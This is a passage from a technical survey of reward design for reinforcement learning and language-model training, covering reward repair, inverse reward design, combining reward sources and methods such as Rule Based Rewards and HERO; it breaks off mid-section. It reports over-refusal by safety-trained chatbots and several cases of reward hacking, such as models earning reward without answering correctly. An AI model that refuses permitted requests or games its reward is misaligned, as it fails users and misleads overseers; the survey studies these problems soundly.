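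The paper proves two kinds of guarantee. The first bounds PBRR's total shortfall from the best policy over $T$ rounds. The bound grows roughly with $\sqrt T$, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. This result assumes that an episode's total reward is a linear function of known features, and it applies to a version of PBRR that sometimes ignores the reference policy and compares the two policies whose difference is most uncertain. Finding those policies is intractable on the four test problems, so the researchers switched this feature off, and the bound does not cover those experiments. They ran the full version on three random problems with six states each, and its shortfall grew more slowly than $\sqrt T$. But they had to shrink one of the theory's confidence margins, because at its proper size it never ruled out any policy.

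The other guarantee covers PBRR with that feature off. If two successive rounds produce the same policy, that policy is at least as good as the reference. The proof assumes that:

- labels contain no noise and depend on how much worse the agent's choices were than the best ones available;
- the labels include every possible pair of episodes from the two policies;
- the repaired reward agrees with every label, and the agent finds its best policy.

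The experiments used the algorithm in the proof but did not meet all of the proof's conditions, because they relied on noisy labels based on total reward, a sample of episodes, and ordinary training that may not find the best policy. The guarantee is also modest when the reference policy is weak, since a policy can do at least as well as a random one and still be poor. The paper's claim that a repaired reward is unhackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues follows from this guarantee and covers only the trained policy and the reference. It does not rule out a third policy that scores higher on the repaired reward and lower on the true one.

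### Why residual models worked on robot arms but not here

Residual models did very well in Cao and colleagues' experiments and poorly in these. The tomato task offers the clearest explanation. After the first round of training, the robot walks straight to the sprinkler, passing three tomatoes on the way, and stays there. Its episodes differ mainly in how many of those tomatoes it waters. The labels correctly rank episodes higher when it waters more, so the correction raises the reward along that route, and the next policy follows it even more reliably. Each round adds accurate labels about one corner of the grid but none about the tomatoes at the top, which the robot never visits.

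On the robot arm, the written reward draws the gripper towards the object. There, small variations in movement produce visible differences, such as whether the button moves or stays still, or whether the cube slips or rises. Labels on clips of these movements cover what the written reward leaves out. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill suspect that this is why the method succeeded on the arm. A very incomplete written reward can still be a good starting point for a residual if following it leads the agent to states where comparisons are informative. If it leads the agent away from those states, more labels of the same kind won't help, and the designer needs another source of episodes, such as a reference policy.

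The two sets of experiments are hard to compare directly, partly because they used different learning algorithms. Cao and colleagues also used 50-step clips, while the later tests mostly used whole episodes of 100 to 300 steps, which give much less information about which step was good. The later tests kept the limit of ±1 on the residual, so the residual model would have failed even with perfect labels wherever a written reward favours bad behaviour by more than 2 per step. PBRR's own correction has no such limit in its loss. On the tomato task, however, the researchers could follow the robot's route from round to round, and the lack of exploration is a convincing explanation.

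### The cost of each round

Volunteers provided 400 of the labels in the two papers' experiments, and a program with access to the true reward provided the rest. The reliance on simulated labels matters more for PBRR because it uses so many labels at once. If a public health expert took one minute to compare two 192-step simulations of COVID policy, the 6,241 labels in a single round would take about 104 hours. Those labels compare only 158 episodes, so rating each episode once might take far less time, although the researchers did not test this. They used simulated labels partly because so many expert judgments would have been too expensive.

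Each round also requires training a new policy and recording its episodes, which may be slow in a detailed simulator and dangerous on a real patient or road. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, try to avoid this. One language model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator, and together they write a short list of measurable features, such as the number of critical cases and the strictness of a lockdown. The method then generates pairs of outcomes by choosing a random total for each feature, and it learns the feature weights from labels on those pairs, without any agent acting in the environment. It discards the designer's original formula instead of correcting it, so it loses the advantage of starting from a partly correct reward.

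Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured success by how well the learned reward ranked 500 real episodes, on a scale from −1 to 1. On the insulin problem with health as the goal, a reward learned from pairs that a language model labeled according to a realistic written description scored 0.85. A reward that a language model wrote directly from the same description scored 0.27. On one version of the traffic problem, direct prompting did better. They did not train policies on the learned rewards, so these scores don't show whether an agent would find a way to exploit those rewards. They also have not yet tried the method with human labelers, who may find it hard to choose between two pandemics that could never happen.

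## Treating both rewards as evidence about the true objective

A corrected reward is still a single formula, and an agent trained on it treats every number as settled, including those for situations that no label covered. A designer can instead keep a probability distribution over possible true objectives and update it on both sources. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a candidate true reward $r^*$, given the hand-written reward and the labels $D$, is

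$$P(r^* \mid r^{\text{hand}}, D) \;\propto\; P(r^{\text{hand}} \mid r^*)\; P(D \mid r^*)\; P(r^*)$$

The first factor is the probability that a designer with the candidate objective would have written this formula, so it requires a model of how designers write rewards. The second comes from the Bradley–Terry model. The third is the prior, or how plausible the candidate was at the start.

### What a written reward is evidence of

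Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed such a model. They assume that a designer tries out rewards in a training environment and tends to keep one that produces good behaviour there. If $\tilde w$ are the written weights, $w^*$ the true ones and $\phi(\xi)$ the feature totals of a trajectory $\xi$ (such as steps taken and time on grass), then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,\big]\Big)$$

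where the expectation covers the trajectories that an agent optimising $\tilde w$ takes in the training environment. A larger β means a more reliable designer.

Suppose a robot has to cross a garden with a lawn. The designer can either penalise grass, which sends the robot round on a dirt path, or ignore it, which sends the robot straight across. If the owner minds the robot crossing the grass, the path is worth 5 and the shortcut 3. If not, the values are reversed. With β = 1, the designer writes the penalty with probability $e^5/(e^5+e^3)$, or 0.88, if the owner minds, and with probability 0.12 if not. If both cases were equally likely at first, seeing the penalty makes it 88% likely that the owner minds.

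The training garden contains no lava. If one candidate objective subtracts 5 points for crossing lava and another adds 5, the two still agree on the value of every trajectory in that garden. The written reward therefore can't separate them, and the probability of each stays at 50%. This holds even if the written reward gives lava a weight of zero. Under the Gaussian prior behind residual models, by contrast, that zero would be evidence that the true value is close to zero.

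The denominator had two terms in this example because the designer had two options. In a real problem, it has a term for every reward the designer might have written, and computing each term requires working out how an agent would behave under that reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate the denominator in two ways. The first uses a random sample of alternative rewards. The second treats the behaviour in training as if it were β demonstrations by an expert and applies inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour.

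### Planning for the worst plausible reward

An agent that maximises expected reward under this distribution acts exactly as if it were certain of the average weights. Suppose the agent loses one point per step, and each patch of lava is equally likely to lose it 5 points or gain it 5. The average value of lava is then zero, so the agent prefers a 10-step route over one patch of lava to a 14-step route around it.

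Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of weights $w_i$ from the distribution and choose the trajectory whose worst case is best:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_i\; w_i^\top \phi(\xi)$$

The short route scores −15 in its worst case and the long one −14, so the robot takes the long one. Taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole trajectory, probably because a single sample rarely contains a bad value for every kind of terrain.

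This kind of planning needs a reference point. If an option scores zero under every sampled reward, the agent picks it unless another option is better under all of them, and which option scores zero is usually arbitrary. Measuring rewards relative to the average features of the training behaviour worked best, perhaps because the test maps were so similar to the training map.

The experiments used grid maps with grass, dirt and a target, and the test maps added 5% lava. When the features identified the terrain directly, the cautious agent reliably avoided lava that an agent following the written reward literally would cross. It also coped with a form of reward hacking. Two sensors had always agreed in training, but in the test one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The written reward could have referred to either sensor, so the agent went to the target that both sensors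 identified.

Results were similar when the robot saw only 50 raw measurements per square and the designer had fitted the reward to samples of the three safe terrains. They were much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into one of those three types, because the classifier could label lava as the target before any cautious planning took place.

The method makes the robot cautious about anything new, including good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which the robot would avoid for the same reason it avoids the lava. As a remedy, they suggest asking the designer follow-up questions.

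### Adding comparisons to the written reward

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes many kinds of human feedback as approximately rational choices from a set of options. A comparison is a choice between two trajectories, and a written reward is a choice among the formulas the designer could have written. A learner can then multiply the likelihoods of the comparison and the written reward, provided their errors are independent given the true reward.

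In their case study, a robot arm must trade off efficient movement against its distance from a person and from a table. They started with 1,371 candidate weightings of these terms. A hand-written reward with equal weights produced the right motion in two training environments and ruled out many candidates, but some of the remaining candidates produced bad motions in two new environments. One improved trajectory and one comparison ruled out those candidates, and all the others gave the best motion in all four environments. The feedback matched known true weights without error, so the study illustrates the method but doesn't test it on people.

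*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) tested the model of written rewards on people. Participants wrote a separate reward for each environment, and the program combined these rewards by multiplying their likelihoods. Compared with writing one reward for all environments, this took 51.4% less time on average and reduced the shortfall from the best possible behaviour by 69.8%. In the grid-world study, participants were trying to reproduce a trajectory shown on the screen, which is easier than working out what they wanted.

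### When one source is confidently wrong

Multiplying likelihoods can give badly wrong results when the model of one source is mistaken. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. She may have said it to impress her friends, or she may be trying to eat better and keep giving in.

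Add a third possibility, that she really wants fruit, and suppose the two models assign these probabilities to what they observed:

| What Alice really wants | Chance of what she said | Chance of what she chose | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.000098 |
| Cake | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.000098 |
| Fruit | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |

If all three were equally likely at first, fruit ends up with a probability of 67%, although both observations count heavily against it. All the products are tiny, which suggests that at least one model is wrong, but normalising them hides how small they are.

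Treating each reward as the true one plus Gaussian noise has a similar problem. If the noise in each has a standard deviation of 1, the combined distribution is centred halfway between the two weights. Its standard deviation is 0.71 whether the weights are 0.1 or 100 apart, even though a serious conflict should make the agent less certain.

### Four requirements that pull against each other

Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore look for a broader distribution. They start from two reward formulas, each written or learned, and ask what an agent needs from the combination if it must act now, ask useful questions, and avoid closing off options it may later want. This gives four requirements:

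1. The distribution should include every reward that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other. If weights go wrong independently, one of these mixtures is probably right.
2. It should include trade-offs between those of the two sources.
3. Where both rewards lead to the same behaviour, the rewards in the distribution should too. Otherwise the agent has little to act on.
4. The behaviours that the two rewards produce should appear about equally often, so that one reward can't drown out the other by using larger numbers.

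Their algorithm, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes behaviours instead of weights:

1. It draws a random share $b$ between 0 and 1.
2. It simulates a set of trajectories. Each comes from an agent optimising the first reward with probability $b$, and otherwise from one optimising the second.
3. It uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward whose policy has the same average features as the set.
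4. It repeats this with new values of $b$. The resulting rewards make up the distribution.

A variant, MIRD-IF (for independent features), also simulates agents that optimise the mixtures in the first requirement. With ten conflicting weights, there would be 1,024 such mixtures.

| Method | Mixed weights | In-between trade-offs | Keeps shared behaviour | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | No | No | If the two behaviours match on every feature | No |
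| Gaussian | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| MIRD | No | Not if several features conflict | Yes, feature by feature | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Only if all the mixtures also match | Yes |

If the true reward is linear in the features and the planner is exact, acting on any reward in MIRD's distribution does at least as well, by the true reward, as acting on the worse of the two original rewards. This is because every reward in the distribution leads to average features somewhere between those of the two original behaviours. A weighted sum has no such guarantee. In NetHack, *Motif*'s summed rewards produced a trick that neither reward had produced alone.

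### The cooking test

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested seven methods in a small grid world where an agent can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then cake or toast. None of these steps can be undone. The agent scores each action by its expected value minus a penalty for lost options:

$$Q(s,a) - \kappa\; \mathbb{E}_r\big[\max(Q_r(s,\varnothing) - Q_r(s,a),\, 0)\big]$$

Here $Q_r$ is the return the agent can still get under reward $r$, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and κ sets the strength of the penalty.

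In one test, the first reward gave 3 for cake and 1 for pasta, and the second gave 3 for toast and 1 for pasta. With MIRD, the agent made dough, which keeps both cake and toast possible. With MIRD-IF, it left the flour alone, because combining the second reward's zero for cake with the first reward's zero for toast makes pasta the best dish. Making dough satisfies the third requirement and leaving the flour alone satisfies the first, so no method could satisfy both.

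In another test, both rewards favoured cake, with weights of 1 and about 0.1. The agent made cake under every method except the Gaussian one, whose distribution for the cake weight had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The agent didn't make cake in that case because the distribution left a 22% chance that Alice dislikes it.

In the last test, one reward gave toast a weight of 1 and the other gave cake a weight between 0.01 and 0.7. The sensible choice was to make dough and stop. The weighted sum always made toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to make toast, but they sometimes did nothing because inverse reinforcement learning had assigned dough a negative value. The tests did not cover learning by asking questions, which is the main reason for the second requirement.

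### Four flights and two opinions

Krasheninnikov and colleagues illustrate the second requirement with an assistant that has to book a flight for Alice. She has said that she wants the shortest flight, which suggests weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. Her past bookings were mostly cheap, which suggests −9 and −1. The table scores each flight under both rewards and under their average:

| Flight | (−1, −9) | (−9, −1) | Average (−5, −5) |
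|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | **−18** | −50 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | **−35** |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 |
| $9, 1 hour | **−18** | −82 | −50 |

The average of the two rewards picks the $2 flight, which neither ranks first. This is a reasonable compromise if both sources exaggerate. Under the first reward, an hour of Alice's time is worth $9, and under the second it is worth 11 cents. The $2 flight is best for anyone who values an hour at between 25 cents and $1.33, and the true figure could easily be in that range.

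But one source may be wrong. If Alice's past bookings were cheap because her employer insisted, an hour really is worth $9 to her. The $2 flight then saves her $7 but takes four hours longer, for a net loss of $29.

Like any weighted sum, the average also depends on the arbitrary scale of each reward. Dividing the second reward by 9 doesn't change how it ranks the flights, but the averages become −1 and −4.56, so the $9 flight now has the higher average.

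MIRD would not resolve this either. Cost plus hours is 10 for both the first and last flights, so it averages 10 for any mix of them. The two flights in between total 7 and 8, so hardly any reward in MIRD's distribution would lead to booking them. MIRD-IF does include rewards that would lead to booking the $2 flight, because two of its mixtures weight cost and hours equally.

It is better to ask Alice, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend. Two comparisons are enough if she answers accurately. The assistant first asks whether she prefers the $2 flight or the $6 one. If she picks the $2 flight, it asks her to compare that with the $1 flight. Otherwise, it asks her to compare the $6 and $9 flights. Booking the compromise without asking makes sense only if she can't be reached in time or a mistake would do less harm than interrupting her.

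### Using uncertainty to choose questions

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) turns reward writing into a series of questions. The program offers the designer a few candidate rewards, and the designer picks the one that produces the best behaviour in the training environment. The program chooses the candidates so that the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty as much as possible. Ordinary inverse reward design learns only which behaviour is best in that environment. Offering deliberately limited rewards also reveals preferences between second-best options, such as a cheap overnight flight and a more expensive daytime one. In tests with simulated designers, after as few as five questions, even randomly chosen small sets of rewards led to better results in new environments than a single choice from the full set. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) instead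 chooses new environments to show the designer.

More recently, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, targeted questions at gaps left by demonstrations. The demonstrations come from a person who attended to some features of a task and neglected others. Their program keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and asks for comparisons between options that differ mainly in the neglected features. In simulation, this method gave 13.0% more reward than standard questioning after five questions. In a study with 12 people, both the targeted questions and an explanation of the robot's uncertainty improved the learned reward significantly.

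The study gave the program the correct list of neglected features. If the program must infer the list and wrongly includes a well-taught feature, it discards good information and needs more answers to recover it. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) also uses comparisons to narrow down uncertain weights, starting from reward terms derived from a task description.

Although none of these systems does so, a similar program could find pairs of clips that a written reward and a preference reward rank in opposite order, then ask people to compare the pairs where the choice matters most. Finding these pairs would take little compute because both rewards can score stored clips.

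*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives a reward less weight where several value estimates disagree with each other, or where simulated annotators do, without asking anyone for input. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simple grid worlds and simulated control tasks.

### Larger problems

Most of these results come from small problems. Mindermann and colleagues used one-step flight choices and 10-by-10 grids, and could compute the distribution exactly because they limited it to a million candidate rewards. MIRD has to solve a complete inverse reinforcement learning problem for every reward it samples.

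In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) avoid this cost by training a neural network to output a mean and a variance for the reward of each state and action. They fit the network jointly to comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and moments when a supervisor stopped the agent. On benchmarks that included continuous control, reward distributions learned from combined feedback outperformed those learned from any single type, and the resulting policies were more robust to changes in the environment.

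Hand-written rewards are not among the four types in *MAVRL*. Adding them would require a likelihood like the one in inverse reward design, which depends on how an agent would behave under every alternative reward formula. *MAVRL* multiplies likelihoods on the assumption that errors are independent, so a source that gives strong evidence for the wrong reward could still distort the result.

### Errors that both sources share

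Suppose the written reward for a robot that scratches a patient's itch has no term for force, and the people labelling its clips can't see force on video. Both sources rank a quick, painful scratch above a slow, gentle one. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, their agreement raises the probability that the ranking is right to about 99%. If they always make the same mistakes, the probability stays at 90%, but a calculation that assumes independence still gives 99%.

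Comparing the sources can't reveal an error they share. MIRD is especially vulnerable to shared errors because it preserves whatever the two behaviours have in common. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that the more a method relies on agreement, the less it can recover when both rewards are wrong. Singha's method explicitly assumes that errors in the reward are small wherever disagreement is small, which is false when the sources share an error.

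Inverse reward design offers some protection if force is among the features and hardly varied during training, because the weight on force then stays uncertain. If force isn't among the features, no candidate reward can penalise it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method can't be expected to work unless some candidate comes reasonably close to the true reward. Jeon and colleagues add that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

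A learner can sometimes correct for a known blind spot in a person's judgment. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a person who rates pieces of code and overlooks a security flaw in one of them. The ratings alone may fit both the true reward and a wrong one. If the learner is also given what the person believed about each piece of code, including the mistaken belief, it can sometimes recover the true reward. For the scratching robot, the learner would need both the information that the labelers couldn't judge force and clips or measurements in which the effect of force shows up some other way.

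## Rules and answer checkers combined with reward models in language-model training

A rater who overlooks a security flaw in code may also miss a plain mistake in what it computes. Running the code against tests can catch many such mistakes with little effort, but tests can't show whether an explanation is clear or a story is moving. Language-model developers therefore often combine written rules or checkers with a reward model.

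Each complete answer usually gets a single reward. In the most common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's *advantage* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. (Some versions leave out the division.) Adding a constant to every score changes no advantage, so the arbitrary constant in the reward model's scores has no effect. Their arbitrary unit still matters when a developer adds them to another reward term. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

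### Rule-Based Rewards

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe an OpenAI method for teaching a chatbot which requests to refuse and how to refuse them. Their reward model had been trained only on comparisons of helpfulness, none of which involved unsafe requests, and they wanted to add a detailed safety policy.

Human labels had caused problems in safety training. Some annotators ranked answers about self-harm higher if they included a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. The first chatbot trained on human safety labels refused every acceptable request in the evaluation, because annotators had ranked needless refusals low in too few examples. The researchers had to fix the data before using it as a baseline.

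Their own method has three parts:

1. The developers break the policy into *propositions*, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request".
2. A language model acting as grader reads the prompt and the answer and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. These probabilities are the features $\phi_i$. A few more features give the probability that the answer belongs to a broader class, such as ideal or unacceptable.
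3. A weighted sum of the features is the rule-based reward, and the program adds it to the reward model's score:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

Requests that call for a flat refusal have 20 features, those that call for a sympathetic refusal have 23, and those the chatbot should answer have 18. The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to tune the grader's instructions.

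#### Fitting the weights to synthetic rankings

The weights come from rankings that need no human judgment. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model writes four answers to order. If the chatbot should refuse, these are one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with the forbidden content. The policy's rules determine how the four should rank. A program then chooses the weights to minimise the average over ranked pairs of

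$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{better})\big)$$

The loss on a pair is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1.

Suppose the helpfulness model gives 0.2 to a polite refusal, 0.5 to a judgmental refusal and 2.0 to an answer that complies with a dangerous request. The policy requires the reverse order. Weights of −1.3 on "judgmental" and −3.8 on "complies" change the totals to 0.2, −0.8 and −1.8, and the loss on all three pairs is zero. If the helpfulness model's scores had been ten times larger, the same procedure would have produced weights of −4 and −20. The developers therefore don't have to guess how the two units compare, which is the main difficulty with an ordinary weighted sum. This is a residual reward model with the roles swapped, because the learned reward stays fixed and the training fits the rule-based term.

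There are so few weights that fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per type of response were enough. If the policy changes, the developers can edit the rules and refit the weights without collecting new human rankings.

#### What the rules changed

The propositions are hand-written, but a neural network grader determines whether they hold, so the method depends heavily on the grader. Average accuracy rose with grader size across four models. The smallest scored 43.8%, worse than a coin toss, the middle two scored 68.1% and 74.8%, and the largest, comparable in size to GPT-4, scored 93.6%. Chatbots trained with larger graders refused fewer acceptable requests and remained about as safe.

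The main comparison used the largest models. Researchers on the team judged the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. The figures are percentages:

| Training | No forbidden content | Acceptable requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| With rule-based reward | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

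The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, $2ab/(a+b)$, so a poor result on either lowers it. The rules cut needless refusals to 3.0%, from 15.3% with human safety labels, but allowed some forbidden content in 2.7% of answers. A developer who considers one dangerous answer worse than several needless refusals might still prefer the human labels.

The chatbot trained with the rules beat the helpfulness-only chatbot by 1.3 points of F1, which is not much larger than the margin of error. The difference was much clearer on 790 unsafe requests from real conversations, where 69.3% of the helpfulness-only chatbot's answers were free of forbidden content, compared with 96.0% with the rules and 99.8% with human safety labels. The method's own grader made these judgments, but two other automatic tools ranked the three chatbots in the same order. Adding the rules to a reward model trained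 on the human safety labels also reduced over-refusals by 16%, so the rules could correct a learned reward that was too cautious as well as one that was too permissive.

### Extracting the rules from preference labels

OpenAI based its rules on a policy that people had already agreed on, but often no such policy exists for general answer quality. *AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) uses a language model to derive rules from preference labels. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, explains why the preferred answer in a labelled pair is better, then extracts explicit rules from its own reasoning. It then merges the rules from 256 such pairs, which typically leaves 1% to 2% of the rules.

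During training, a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, checks each answer against every rule. The program then adds $10s - 7.5$ to the reward model's score, where $s$ is the share of rules the answer satisfies. Wang and Xiong chose both numbers by hand to make the rule score about as large as the reward model's score. Only the 10 affects training, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which cancels the −7.5. A developer using a different reward model would have to choose the multiplier again, whereas Mu and colleagues' fitting procedure would adjust it automatically.

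On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares answers with GPT-4's and corrects for length, adding the rules raised the win rate from 15.1% to 21.6%. The same reward model without rules reached 16.8% when its settings were tuned to control length. Gains elsewhere were smaller, such as from 76.1% to 77.2% on test prompts from the training dataset. Some of the improvement may have little to do with the rules' content, because the checker's instructions were to count a rule as satisfied only if the answer was also concise. The checker was also somewhat inconsistent. When Wang and Xiong repeated the same checks 100 times with random sampling, about 83% of the verdicts matched the majority.

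The rules come from the same kind of labels as the reward model, so they contain little new evidence about what people want, apart from what DeepSeek-R1 contributes. But people can read and edit the rules. Wang and Xiong also found less reward hacking when the rules were added than with the reward model alone, and suggest that a yes-or-no check can be exploited in fewer ways than a continuous score.

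### HERO: a checker sets the band, a reward model the position

In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a known solution, but it returns only 0 or 1. On a hard prompt, every answer in the group may score 0, which leaves GRPO with no learning signal. A reward model can still score a nearly correct answer above a nonsensical one, though it also gives high scores to some wrong answers. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) combines the program's check with a reward model in a method called HERO (unrelated to HERON).

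HERO first sorts the answers to a prompt into those the checker accepts and those it rejects. Within each set, it rescales the reward model's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If $u$ is the rescaled score, the reward is

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the checker rejects the answer} \\ (1-\beta) + 2\beta u & \text{if it accepts the answer} \end{cases}$$

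For easily checked problems, α and β are both set to 0.05. Rejected answers then receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted answers receive rewards between 0.95 and 1.05, so the reward model's score cannot move an answer from one range to the other.

Here are four answers to one problem, with a plain sum that gives the checker and the reward model equal weight. The advantages leave out the division by the standard deviation:

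| Answer | Checker | Reward model | Sum | Advantage (sum) | HERO | Advantage (HERO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right and clear | 1 | 4 | 5 | +2.25 | 1.05 | +0.55 |
| B: right but clumsy | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.75 | 0.95 | +0.45 |
| C: wrong but polished | 0 | 6 | 6 | +3.25 | 0.05 | −0.45 |
| D: wrong and confused | 0 | −2 | −2 | −4.75 | −0.05 | −0.55 |

The sum reinforces the polished wrong answer most and makes a right answer less likely. HERO reinforces both right answers, the clear one slightly more. A larger weight on the checker would fix the sum in this case. But with weights of 0.9 for the checker and 0.1 for the reward model, a wrong answer still gets a higher total than a right one whenever the reward model scores it more than 9 points higher, and that gap has no upper limit.

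#### Weighting the prompts

HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely, on the reasoning that these are the ones where the model still has something to learn. If $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of the scores for a prompt and $\bar\sigma$ its running average, the weight is

$$w = w_{\min} + \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{1 + e^{-k(\sigma_u - \bar\sigma)}}$$

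With $w_{\min}$ = 0.5, $w_{\max}$ = 2 and $k$ = 5, a prompt with average spread gets a weight of 1.25. A prompt with a spread 0.5 above average gets 1.89, and one 0.5 below gets 0.61. The formula uses raw reward-model scores, so the right value of $k$ depends on their scale.

Multiplying all the rewards for a prompt by $w$ has no effect if GRPO then divides by their standard deviation, because the weight cancels. Tao and colleagues call their weighting step "advantage reweighting", which suggests that they apply the weight after that division.

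#### Results on checkable and hard-to-check problems

Tao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 2,000 easily checked problems, 2,000 hard-to-check problems, or 1,000 of each. Each cell gives two scores, which are the average percentage of right answers on four easily checked tests and on two hard-to-check tests that GPT-4o graded against reference answers. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2 and 47.1.

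| Training problems | Reward model only | Checker only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily checked | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Both | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO had the highest average every time, and again with a weaker starting model. Its lead over the reward model was smallest on the hard-to-check training problems, where the checker contributes least. The researchers built that set from problems on which a generated solution had failed the checker, so it probably includes many wrong answers as well as right ones in awkward formats.

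A weighted sum of the checker and reward-model scores barely improved on the checker alone. Across checker weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the best scores were 58.7 on the checkable tests and 61.4 on one of the hard-to-check tests, compared with 58.3 and 61.0 for the checker alone. HERO scored 62.0 and 73.2. A reward model ten times larger made no clear difference, and grading the rejected answers helped more than grading the accepted ones. Weighting prompts raised the score on the hard-to-check test from 69.4 to 73.2, but that test has only 250 problems, so the gain could be due to chance.

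#### When the checker is wrong

Rule-based checkers in mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers, for instance because the elements of a set are listed in a different order. Tao and colleagues tested three checkers on 750 answers to hard-to-check problems. The best rejected 32% of the correct answers and the strictest rejected 90%, while none accepted more than 1.6% of the wrong ones. With a low threshold, the reward model accepted 92% of the correct answers but also 46% of the wrong ones.

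If answer C in the example is right but the checker misread its format, HERO still gives it 0.05, and training makes the model less likely to produce it. The reward model can't raise C above B, no matter how highly it scores C.

If the checker instead rejects all four answers, HERO turns the same scores into rewards of 0.05 for C, 0.025 for A, about −0.01 for B and −0.05 for D. These differences are small, but if GRPO divides by the rewards' standard deviation, the advantages are +1.24, +0.58, −0.41 and −1.40, about as large as in any other group. The reward model's scores then completely determine the update, which strongly reinforces C whether it is a correct answer that the checker missed or a wrong answer that is merely polished.

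When Tao and colleagues trained a model on hard-to-check problems using only the reward model, its average reward score rose from below 5 to over 40, but its accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero by step 150. HERO's accuracy didn't collapse, probably because groups containing both accepted and rejected answers kept pushing the model toward accepted ones.

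Wrong answers that pass the checker are the opposite problem. In HERO, the reward model can lower their reward by at most 0.1, and never below 0.95. This matters little with the mathematics checkers above, but much more in programming, where Liu and colleagues found that tests often accept wrong fixes.

### A gate that opens gradually

Some tasks have partly right answers, so a gate can open partway. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained a small model to answer questions by searching, using only hand-written reward terms. One term measured the overlap $f$ between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1. The others, the behaviour terms, rewarded answers supported by the retrieved text and penalised excessive, repeated or malformed searches. When the terms were simply added together, the training reward rose to about 0.50 between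 steps 500 and 1,000, while the share of new questions answered exactly right fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The model had learned to earn reward from the behaviour terms without answering correctly.

Verma then multiplied the behaviour terms, $b$ in total, by a factor that grows with correctness:

$$r = f + f\,\sigma(f)\,b$$

where σ is the logistic function. The factor $f\sigma(f)$ is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a right one. A preference reward could take the place of $b$.

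Large penalties can make a right answer score below a completely wrong one, because the gate doesn't apply penalties to completely wrong answers. If $b$ is −2, a right answer gets 1 − 1.46 = −0.46, while a wrong answer gets 0. Right answers score higher only if $b$ is above about −1.37. The gated reward also provides no training signal about behaviour if nearly every answer is wrong. In that case, Verma recommends starting with supervised training on examples or giving partial credit.

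### Penalties written while the model trains

There is no checker for counselling or fiction, and a reward model may be the best available measure of quality. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, keep it as the main reward and add written penalties as the policy finds ways to exploit it. Their method is called Dynalize. Every five training steps, it updates a list of penalties:

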